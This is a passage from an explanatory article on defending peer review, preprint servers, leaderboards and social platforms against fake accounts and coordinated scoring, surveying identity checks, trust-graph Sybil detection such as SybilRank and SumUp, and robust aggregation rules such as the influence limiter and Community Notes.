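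An institutional address gives investigators an institution to contact, but fake reviewers can have one too, as the 94 with confirmed addresses did. A reader commenting on Retraction Watch's article about that case said that some universities sell blocks of addresses to outsiders and that paper mills use them. Shah told Retraction Watch that OpenReview blocked the 94 profiles before they could do any real damage, but also estimated that about one in 200 reviewer profiles could be fake. That would be about 124 at a conference the size of AAAI 2026.

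OpenReview moderates the profiles of people without an institutional email address before activating them. *Expediting Profile Activation* recommends that these people provide a homepage that shows their email address and career details. According to *Signing up for OpenReview*, this can be a personal website or a GitHub page. An impostor could make either one. OpenReview rejects a link that already appears on another account, which catches careless duplicates but not an impostor who makes a new page for each profile.

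A user who logs in through their institution signs in on their university's page, and the university confirms that it recognises them. The university can keep a record of each login and investigate misuse. But it may give logins to former students and others who do no research there, and it does not always tell the publisher which kind of user has signed in.

An impostor can easily copy a scientist's list of publications, but cannot normally log in to the account the scientist used to submit them. Shah and colleagues therefore recommend checking that a reviewer uses the same email address or account as for their earlier papers. Platforms could also ask reviewers to log in through ORCID, which gives researchers a permanent ID number, and compare that number with the one on the publications. An ORCID number alone proves little, because ORCID doesn't verify people's identities or prevent duplicates.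 STM recommends relying on ORCID's "trust markers", entries that another organisation has confirmed, such as a university's statement that it employs the researcher. A publisher can then ask that organisation about a suspicious claim.

Publication checks do not suit people who have not published yet, and a record bought from a paper mill can pass them. Lloyd suggests looking at the whole record, because fake identities tend to have either no publications or implausibly many.

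Passports are harder to obtain in bulk, but checking one does not show that its holder can judge a paper. A site can detect the same passport being used twice only if it keeps a record of the first use. Shah and colleagues thought it was not currently feasible in practice to collect internationally recognised proof of identity from reviewers online. STM expects such intrusive checks to deter many researchers, and its guidance treats passports as a last resort.

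### Proving that someone is one person

Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024), in *Personhood Credentials*, proposed a way for people to show that they are real without giving their names. An issuer, such as a government, checks each person and gives them one credential, which contains a secret number. In a simplified version, the person's device joins a site by calculating

tag = hash(secret, name of the site)

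It also sends a cryptographic proof that the secret belongs to a valid credential, without revealing the secret. The same credential always produces the same tag on the same site, so the site can detect a second registration. A credential's tags on different sites look unrelated, so the sites and the issuer cannot combine them into a record of what the person does online.

This would suit a leaderboard, which only has to count each person once. A conference also has to know who each reviewer is so that it can judge their expertise and look for conflicts of interest. Adler and colleagues also recognised that people might get credentials from several issuers, or lend or sell them. The system would then limit how many accounts a person could open, but would not guarantee that each person had only one.

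### Vouching at arXiv

First-time submitters to the preprint server arXiv used to need only an address at a reputable institution, but since 21 January 2026 they have needed an endorsement from an established arXiv author in the same field, according to Jones (2026). Ralph Wijers, an astronomer at the University of Amsterdam, told Jones that the change was a response to a growing number of fraudulent submissions.

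In mathematics, people can still qualify automatically if they have both an institutional address and a paper that a co-author submitted, according to *Math Endorsement*. A fake identity would therefore need a real co-author, or at least one that arXiv had already accepted.

arXiv requires only one endorsement, so in Douceur's model a single dishonest endorser could admit any number of fakes. arXiv slows this down by requiring endorsers to have several papers in the field that are at least three months old, so newly admitted fakes cannot immediately endorse others. It can also suspend endorsers. Shah and colleagues stress that vouching deters misconduct only if the consequences reach the people who vouched. But endorsers need not check that a paper is correct, and harsh penalties for honest mistakes would discourage them from helping strangers.

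### Looking for fakes in a network of trust

The millions of friendships on social networks are informal endorsements, and software can use them to look for fake accounts without asking anyone for documents. The idea is that an attacker can create any number of accounts and link them to one another, but has to persuade a real person to accept each link between a fake account and an honest one. If few people accept, only a few of these links, called *attack edges*, connect the large region of fakes to the honest region.

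A random walk starts at a trusted account and repeatedly moves to a randomly chosen friend. If the honest region is well connected, a short walk can end almost anywhere inside it but will rarely find an attack edge. Let g be the number of attack edges, w the number of steps, and D the total number of friends on honest users' lists. If the starting account is a random honest one, with popular accounts proportionally more likely, then

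chance of reaching a fake ≤ wg/D

If a million honest users have 20 friends each, D is 20 million. With 1,000 attack edges, a walk of 20 steps has at most a 0.1% chance of reaching a fake account. The formula does not include the number of fakes, so creating another million would not help the attacker unless more real people befriended them.

*SybilGuard* (Yu, Kaminsky and colleagues, 2006) turned this into a test for newcomers. A trusted user and a newcomer each trace long random routes through the network, and the user accepts the newcomer if the routes cross. Two honest users' routes almost always do. Each account fixes in advance which link a route will leave by, depending on the link it arrived on, so routes that enter the honest region through the same attack edge all continue along the same path. This limits how many different fakes can pass. *SybilLimit* (Yu, Gibbons and colleagues,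 2008) used many short routes instead and achieved a much better limit. With n honest users, the maximum number of fakes accepted grows in proportion to

- g√n log n for SybilGuard
- g log n for SybilLimit

When a network grows from 10,000 users to a million, the limit on fake accounts accepted per attack edge grows 15-fold under SybilGuard but only 1.5-fold under SybilLimit. In experiments with a million users, SybilLimit accepted about 1/200 as many fake accounts as SybilGuard.

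SybilRank, which Cao, Sirivianos and colleagues described in *Aiding the Detection of Fake Accounts in Large Scale Social Online Services* (2012), ranks existing accounts. It divides a fixed amount of trust among a few accounts that staff have checked, then repeatedly splits each account's trust equally among its friends. It stops after about log n rounds, where n is the number of accounts, before much trust has reached the fake accounts. It then divides each account's trust by its number of friends and ranks the accounts by the result. If the attacker's links to honest users are random, the number of fakes that rank above honest users is at most proportional to g log n, where g is the number of those links.

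The Spanish social network Tuenti tried SybilRank on its own users. About 90% of the 200,000 accounts that SybilRank ranked as most suspicious deserved suspension, compared with about 5% of the accounts that staff inspected after user complaints. The ranking made inspection far more productive, but these figures do not show how many fakes it ranked as less suspicious and therefore missed.

Yang, Wilson and colleagues (2011) studied more than 650,000 fake accounts on the Chinese network Renren in *Uncovering Social Network Sybils in the Wild*. They found that the fakes had mainly befriended real users and so blended into the network instead of forming a separate region. Only a small share had links to other fakes, and most of those links were accidental.

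The mathematical limits offer little protection when fake accounts have many real friends. If 10,000 fakes each have ten real friends, there are 100,000 attack edges (g). With a million honest users (n), log n is about 20 in base 2, so g log n is about two million. The limit on accepted fakes is this figure multiplied by a constant, which would have to be below about 1/200 for the guarantee to exclude any of them. The methods may therefore work better where people accept only friends they know.

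Honest users may also be poorly connected to the rest of a network. In *Measuring the Mixing Time of Social Graphs*, Mohaisen, Yun and Kim (2010) found that random walks needed many more steps to spread through real social networks than designers had assumed. A conference that applied these methods to co-authorship might give little trust to honest researchers in an isolated specialty. A paper mill could meanwhile connect its clients to the main network by selling them authorship on papers with established scientists.

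### Honest people who fail and dishonest people who pass

Even an accurate check can stop more honest people than impostors. Suppose 25,000 people apply to review and, in line with Shah's estimate, 125 of them are impostors. A check that stops 90% of the impostors and 2% of the honest applicants would stop about 112 impostors and almost 500 honest applicants.

Some groups would fail identity checks more often than others. Independent scholars and people at small institutions may have no recognised email address, and researchers who move often may prefer a personal one. In a comment on Retraction Watch's article, a retired scientist who still reviews papers asked what would happen to people who had lost their institutional email. In *Open Letter* (2026), an independent researcher describes asking arXiv to relax its endorsement rule because of a disability and being told that it could not make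 exceptions. The letter gives only one side of the exchange, but the rule clearly favours people who already know an endorser.

Lloyd therefore wants every platform to offer several equivalent ways to prove an identity. This is fairer, but attackers will choose the easiest one, so all of them must be about equally hard to cheat. Publishers also compete for papers, and STM warns that some authors may move to the journals with the fewest checks. It suggests stricter checks for roles with more power. Editors and guest editors, for example, need more scrutiny than referees because they can accept papers. Hylke Koers of STM accepts that no framework can eliminate all fraud, according to The Publication Plan's *Restoring trust in science* (2025).

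Stronger identity checks can also put honest reviewers at risk. The OpenReview leak in 2025 exposed reviewers to bribes and harassment, and a leak of passport details would have been worse. A platform can reduce this risk by deleting identity documents after checking them and keeping only enough information to recognise when the same document is used again.

When a check makes fake identities expensive, attackers may rent real ones. In the earlier Chatbot Arena example, 450 accounts with confirmed phone numbers cost $117. If each account instead required a real person's credential, and people rented theirs out for $20 each, the same attack would cost $9,000. That would deter a prankster, but perhaps not a company trying to move its model from second place to first.

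Identity checks do not stop real people from colluding under their own names, but they can make bans more effective because they make it harder for a banned colluder to return with a new account.

### Limits on each person's submissions

Some systems limit how much each person can do, which works only if they can tell people apart. Since 1 October 2026, arXiv has allowed each submitter two new papers per calendar month and three active submissions at a time. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, calls the rule a stopgap. Before AI, Boboris explains, people could write only so many papers, and volunteer moderators restricted the few who submitted far more. Monthly submissions to arXiv rose from 20,569 in September 2024 to 40,363 in September 2026. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, said that a fairly small proportion of authors were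 taking up much of the moderators' time with low-quality papers (Gault, 2026).

The limit applies to the person who submits a paper, not its co-authors, so the astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to divide submissions among their members. In a critique of the policy, Avasthi (2026) notes that rejected papers also count toward the limit, and objects that the number of available moderators now determines how much science enters the record each month.

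A limit like this probably makes an extra account more valuable. When one account could submit as many papers as the moderators tolerated, a second added little. Under the limit, each extra account allows up to 24 more papers a year. Someone who wanted to post 20 papers that cited one another, as in the ChatGPT experiment on Google Scholar, would need ten months with one account but only one month with ten. This is an inference from the incentives, not evidence that people have opened extra accounts.

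The January endorsement rule works against this incentive because each new identity now needs someone to vouch for it. The limit therefore depends on how reliable the endorsements are. A paper mill may not need fake identities, since ten real clients with arXiv accounts could submit 20 papers a month between them.

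## Scoring rules that limit what a coordinated group can gain

Identity checks cannot stop all fake accounts or collusion, so a site has to combine scores without knowing which ones are honest. *Robust aggregation* means combining them so that a minority of extreme or coordinated scores has limited effect.

### Mean, median and trimmed mean

Suppose nine honest judges give an item 3, 4, 4, 5, 5, 5, 6, 6 and 7 on a ten-point scale, and an attacker adds accounts that all give it 10. The median is the middle score, or the average of the middle two if the count is even. The trimmed mean here drops the highest and lowest 20% of scores, rounded down to a whole number at each end, and averages the rest.

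| Fake scores of 10 | Mean | Trimmed mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5 |
| 1 | 5.5 | 5.2 | 5 |
| 3 | 6.3 | 6.0 | 5.5 |
| 6 | 7.0 | 7.1 | 6 |
| 8 | 7.4 | 7.6 | 7 |
| 10 | 7.6 | 8.0 | 10 |

A single fake barely moves the trimmed mean, but with six fakes the trimmed mean does slightly worse than the plain mean. Trimming removes three of the six fakes, but it also removes the three lowest honest scores, which had been keeping the average lower.

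The median tolerates the most fake scores. While honest judges are in the majority, it cannot rise above the highest honest score. Once the fakes outnumber them, it jumps to 10. No rule that uses only these scores and treats all accounts alike could avoid this kind of failure, because the same scores could have come from ten honest judges who loved the item and nine fakes who marked it down.

The median is also fragile when honest opinion is divided. If six customers give a product five stars and five give it one star, the median is 5. Two fake one-star ratings bring it down to 1, while the mean falls only from 3.2 to 2.8.

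With three or four scores, as in peer review, there is little to trim. Removing the highest and lowest of four scores leaves the middle two, so the trimmed mean and the median are the same. In the earlier example of one ally among four referees, both rules return 5 instead of 6.25. But if two of the four are allies and the honest scores are 3 and 5, both rules return 7.5. Both rules can also ignore an honest referee's score. If three referees give a paper 7 and the fourth gives it 2 after finding a fatal error, both rules still return 7.

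### Why an attacker can copy a reputation

Since a majority of fakes can defeat any rule that counts accounts equally, some systems give more weight to accounts that others trust. They use a *trust graph*, a network in which an arrow from one account to another means the first trusts the second. A reputation function computes a score for each account from this network. PageRank is one such function, with references or web links as the arrows.

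In 2005 Alice Cheng and Eric Friedman proved that a large class of these functions cannot withstand Sybil accounts. Their theorem, as stated in *Informativeness and Incentive Compatibility for Reputation Systems* (Tang, 2008), is that no symmetric, nontrivial reputation function is rank-sybilproof.

- A *symmetric* function depends only on the pattern of arrows, so renaming the accounts changes nothing.
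- A *nontrivial* function does not simply give every account the same score.
- A function is *rank-sybilproof* if nobody can catch up with a higher-ranked account by adding fakes.

In the proof, an attacker copies the rest of the network. Suppose there are four accounts, of which account 4 has the highest score and account 1 belongs to the attacker. The attacker creates fake copies of accounts 2, 3 and 4 and links them to one another and to account 1 in the same pattern as the originals. The network now consists of two identical halves that meet at account 1. Swapping the halves leaves the pattern of links unchanged, so a symmetric function must give account 4 and its copy the same score. Either account 1 now scores as high as account 4, or the copy ranks above account 1. In both cases the attacker controls an account that ranks level with account 4, and no honest user had to trust a fake.

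Loiseau (2016), in *Network Economics*, gives a stronger version of the theorem, which holds even if the attacker can add only one account rather than copy the whole network.

### Scores that start from a trusted account

The copying argument fails if the system measures trust from an account already known to be honest. An attacker can copy that account's links, but the system still measures trust from the original account.

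One such method ranks accounts by their distance from the trusted account. Any route from honest users to the attacker's fakes has to pass through an account that an honest user trusts. If that account is the attacker's main one, the fakes behind it cannot be any closer than it is. The attacker also cannot push back anyone who was already closer, because the shortest route to that person does not run through the attacker. Loiseau lists a distance-based method called PathRank as rank-sybilproof and also as *value-sybilproof*, meaning that fakes cannot raise the attacker's score.

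Another method, maximum flow, scores each account by the most trust that could flow to it from the trusted account when each arrow has a fixed capacity. Fake accounts cannot increase the flow into the attacker's group of accounts, so they cannot raise the attacker's score, and Loiseau classes the method as value-sybilproof. But an attacker may still gain rank by lowering someone else's score. Suppose the attacker scores 3 and account B scores 4, receiving one unit of trust directly and three through the attacker. The attacker can split into two accounts, one that receives the three units and another that endorses B but receives no trust. B's score then falls to 1, which puts the attacker ahead.

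Hopcroft and Sheldon (2008), in *Manipulation-Resistant Reputations Using Hitting Time*, considered Cheng and Friedman's requirement very strong and aimed instead to limit the damage from manipulation. Under PageRank, a page can often triple or quadruple its score by exchanging links with one other page and linking nowhere else, because the imaginary reader keeps coming back. Their method scores a page by the probability that the reader reaches it before jumping to a new starting point. Return visits no longer count, so a page cannot raise its own score by changing its links. It can still harm pages that the reader reaches through it, but it cannot overtake a page with at least twice its score.

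Under this rule, fake pages help an attacker only if some of the reader's walks start at them. Starting every walk from a fixed set of trusted pages prevents this. The protection then depends on choosing the trusted pages well and on the attacker not getting links from honest pages near that set.

### From reputations to votes

A system can stop fake accounts from inflating any one account's reputation and still count too many fake votes. Suppose the attacker receives three units of trust under maximum flow and creates 1,000 fakes. Each fake can score at most 3, but the system calculates each score separately, so all of them can reach 3. If the system weighted votes by reputation, the fakes would add 3,000 to the total. Stannat, Ileri and colleagues (2021), in *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems*, therefore argue for measuring the total gain across all of an attacker's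 accounts. Unlike Loiseau, they call maximum flow rank-sybilproof, but they agree that it fails this stricter test.

*Sybil-Resilient Online Content Voting* (Tran, Min and colleagues, 2009) presents SumUp, a system for sites that rank content by votes. SumUp makes fake accounts share the limited capacity of their links to honest users. A trusted account collects the votes, and each vote must reach it through the trust graph, using one unit of capacity on every link along its route. If 1,000 fake accounts connect to honest users through a single link that can carry one vote, they can deliver only one vote between them.

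Giving every link a capacity of one would also block most honest votes, because they would all have to pass through the collector's few direct links. SumUp therefore distributes extra capacity as tickets. A collector with six tickets and two contacts gives three to each. Each contact keeps one and passes the other two outwards, and this continues until the tickets run out. Links near the collector can then carry many votes, while those farther away carry one. The number of tickets grows with the number of votes the system collects.

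In simulations on the YouTube and Flickr networks, SumUp accepted about one bogus vote for each link between an honest user and the attacker. It collected more than 90% of honest votes when fewer than 1% of honest users voted. SybilLimit, a method described earlier for screening newcomers, let in about 30 fakes per such link on the YouTube network.

The guarantee holds on average but can fail badly if the attacker is close to the collector. In a test where one of the collector's four links led to the attacker, 800 bogus votes got through, twice the number of honest voters. After the collector marked the bogus votes on the first item, the system reduced the capacity of the links that had carried them, and the attacker could cast only 97 on the next. The rule also gives people with several trusted links an incentive to cheat, because they could create a fake account behind each link and vote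 several times. SumUp can limit this by using no more than three incoming links per account.

Tran and colleagues then applied SumUp to real votes on Digg, a news site whose users voted articles onto its front page. Their data covered about three million users and 137,480 articles that Digg had marked as popular between December 2004 and September 2008. They used the site's founder, Kevin Rose, as the collector and looked for popular articles whose votes mostly did not reach him.

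For each of 800 articles, SumUp collected less than half of the votes cast before the article became popular. The researchers inspected 30 of these articles by hand. One was an advertisement, four had fewer than 50 votes in total, and ten had received more than 30% of their votes from accounts opened on the day the article was submitted. The other 15 showed no obvious sign of an attack. Even among the 41 articles for which SumUp collected less than a fifth of the votes, ten of the 30 they inspected showed no obvious sign of one.

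Nobody knew which Digg accounts were fake, so the test cannot give an error rate. Articles that lost more votes under SumUp later attracted more votes against them, which supports the suspicion. In most suspicious cases, however, SumUp rejected the votes because they came from accounts outside the well-connected part of the network. Attackers may not have bothered to connect their fake accounts, but genuine newcomers also have few connections. The clearest evidence came from five articles on which one voter was linked to about 30 others who had similar usernames and all joined on the day of submission.

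### Earning influence by being right

A recommender system can also evaluate raters by their record. *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits* describes the *influence limiter*, which Resnick and Sami introduced in 2007. It applies to the predictions for one user, or for a group who all receive the same recommendations. Each time somebody rates an item, the system records how much the rating changed the prediction. When the user later rates the item, the system can check whether that change made the prediction more or less accurate.

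A rater gains credit for reducing the error and loses credit for increasing it. The system shrinks the effect of each new rating so that the harm it could do never exceeds the rater's credit. Everyone starts with a small allowance of c/n, where n is the number of fake identities the operator wants to withstand and c is the total damage the operator will tolerate. No account can do more than c/n of net harm, so

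total damage from n fake accounts ≤ n × c/n = c

An attacker can earn more influence by rating other items accurately, but this improves the recommendations by at least as much as the attacker can later worsen them. This limit does not depend on the number of honest raters. Raters who want as much influence as possible also have no reason to lie, because accurate ratings earn the most.

This limit also makes the system ignore much of what honest newcomers know. In a simplified example, an item turns out to be good (1) or bad (0), the current prediction is 0.5, and the error is the squared difference between the prediction and the outcome. At full strength, a new rater's vote would move the prediction to 0.8, but the rater has a credit of only 0.01, so the vote gets 1% of that movement and the prediction becomes 0.503. If the item is good, the error falls by about 0.003 and the rater's credit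 rises to 0.013. A rater who is right every time in this situation reaches full influence after 19 ratings. To withstand 100 times as many fake accounts with the same total damage, the operator must cut the starting credit to 0.0001, and the rater then needs 37 ratings.

Resnick and Sami proved that the information lost from each honest rater grows at most in proportion to log(n/c), and that every system with the same guarantee must, in the worst case, lose an amount that grows at this rate. Some loss is unavoidable because a well-informed rater and a lucky random guesser look alike until they have rated many items, and a safe system has to restrain both. No useful recommender can withstand an unlimited number of fakes, since it would have to ignore everyone, so the influence limiter still needs something to keep accounts scarce, such as identity checks.

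The guarantee covers only the immediate damage from a false rating, not the harm if that rating leads the software to misinterpret later, honest ones. Resnick and Sami considered this a serious threat because attackers can predict how a well-known algorithm will react. The method also needs an outcome to check each rating against. A film recommender gets one when the user watches the film, but a conference may never learn whether it should have accepted a rejected paper.

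### Agreement between people who usually disagree

*Bridging-based ranking* rewards agreement across an existing divide instead of a good record. The best-known example is Community Notes on the social network X, where users write short notes to correct or explain posts and other users rate whether the notes are helpful. In the version that the company's researchers described in 2022, when the feature was called Birdwatch, the software predicts the rating that user u gives note n as

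r̂(u,n) = μ + i(u) + i(n) + f(u) · f(n)

Here μ is the general level of ratings, and i(u) measures how generously the user rates. The factors f(u) and f(n) represent the viewpoints of the user and the note. Their product is positive when the viewpoints match and negative when they conflict. i(n) measures how helpful people find the note after allowing for viewpoint, and X shows the note if i(n) is high enough.

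The software estimates viewpoints from the ratings alone. It fits all the numbers together so that the predictions match the ratings as closely as possible, with a penalty for large values. The penalty is heavier for i(n) than for the viewpoint factors, so when a shared viewpoint can explain why people like a note, the software tends to attribute their ratings to that viewpoint instead of raising i(n).

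Suppose there are two camps, with f(u) equal to 1 in the first and −1 in the second. Helpful ratings count as 1 and unhelpful ones as 0. To keep the arithmetic simple, ignore the penalties and set μ and i(u) to zero. The best predictions are then i(n) + f(n) for the first camp and i(n) − f(n) for the second, and each should equal that camp's average rating. Adding the two equations gives

i(n) = (first camp's average + second camp's average) / 2

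The size of each camp has dropped out.

| Ratings | Helpful, first camp | Helpful, second camp | Helpful overall | i(n) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A, honest ratings | 900 of 900 | 0 of 100 | 90% | 0.50 |
| Note A with 1,000 fakes in the first camp | 1,900 of 1,900 | 0 of 100 | 95% | 0.50 |
| Note A with 100 fakes in the second camp | 900 of 900 | 100 of 200 | 91% | 0.75 |
| Note B, honest ratings | 80 of 100 | 80 of 100 | 80% | 0.80 |
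| Note B with 50 fakes in the second camp | 80 of 100 | 80 of 150 | 64% | 0.67 |

Adding a thousand supporters from the camp that already likes note A does not raise its score, but adding 100 fake accounts that pass as members of the opposing camp raises it by half. The software infers viewpoints from ratings, so to pass, an account only has to rate earlier notes as that camp does. The 2022 method also excluded raters who had too often disagreed with the final verdict on notes. A patient attacker can avoid exclusion by voting with the consensus on notes that don't matter to them. Unlike the influence limiter, the method has no proven limit on the damage they can then do.

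The formula also suggests that blocking a note is easier than promoting one. A note needs support from both camps, so an attacker who wants to stop it can concentrate on one camp. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) found in simulations that bad raters making up 5% to 20% of the total could suppress the helpful notes they targeted. Many helpful notes failed to appear even without an attack, and the results depended heavily on how strongly raters favoured their own side. The simulations rely on assumptions about how real raters behave, so the percentages are less certain than the weakness itself.

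### What honest minorities lose

All these rules limit attackers by discounting people who are new, poorly connected or in a minority, and many honest people fit that description. On Digg, only about 15% of accounts belonged to the well-connected part of the network, but those accounts cast 88% of the votes. SumUp could therefore ignore many of the other accounts without reducing the total much. But an article that mainly interested newcomers could have lost most of its votes.

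Established users have an advantage over newcomers because they already have the links or credit that newcomers need. Under a rule that starts from trusted accounts, their friends benefit too. Bridging disadvantages a different minority. If everyone in one camp finds a note helpful but only 20% of the other camp does, i(n) is 0.60, even if the note is correct and the second camp rejects it only because they dislike what it says.

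A site could instead discount accounts that tend to agree with one another, since a ring's members do. By the earlier formula for the effective number of judges, 50 accounts whose judgements correlate at 0.4 would count as about 2.4 people. That weight would suit a ring but would be harsh on 50 honest specialists who agree for good reasons.

Personal scores can avoid part of this conflict. *Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* (Paul Christiano, 2016) proposes a method that helps people decide whom to deal with, while limiting the harm that each malicious or incompetent user can do. Its guarantee covers every group of honest users, including groups with incompatible tastes, so a minority is protected even when the majority disagrees with it. A film site could use such an approach by giving each group different recommendations, but a conference has to make one decision on each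 paper, and a public leaderboard can put only one model first.
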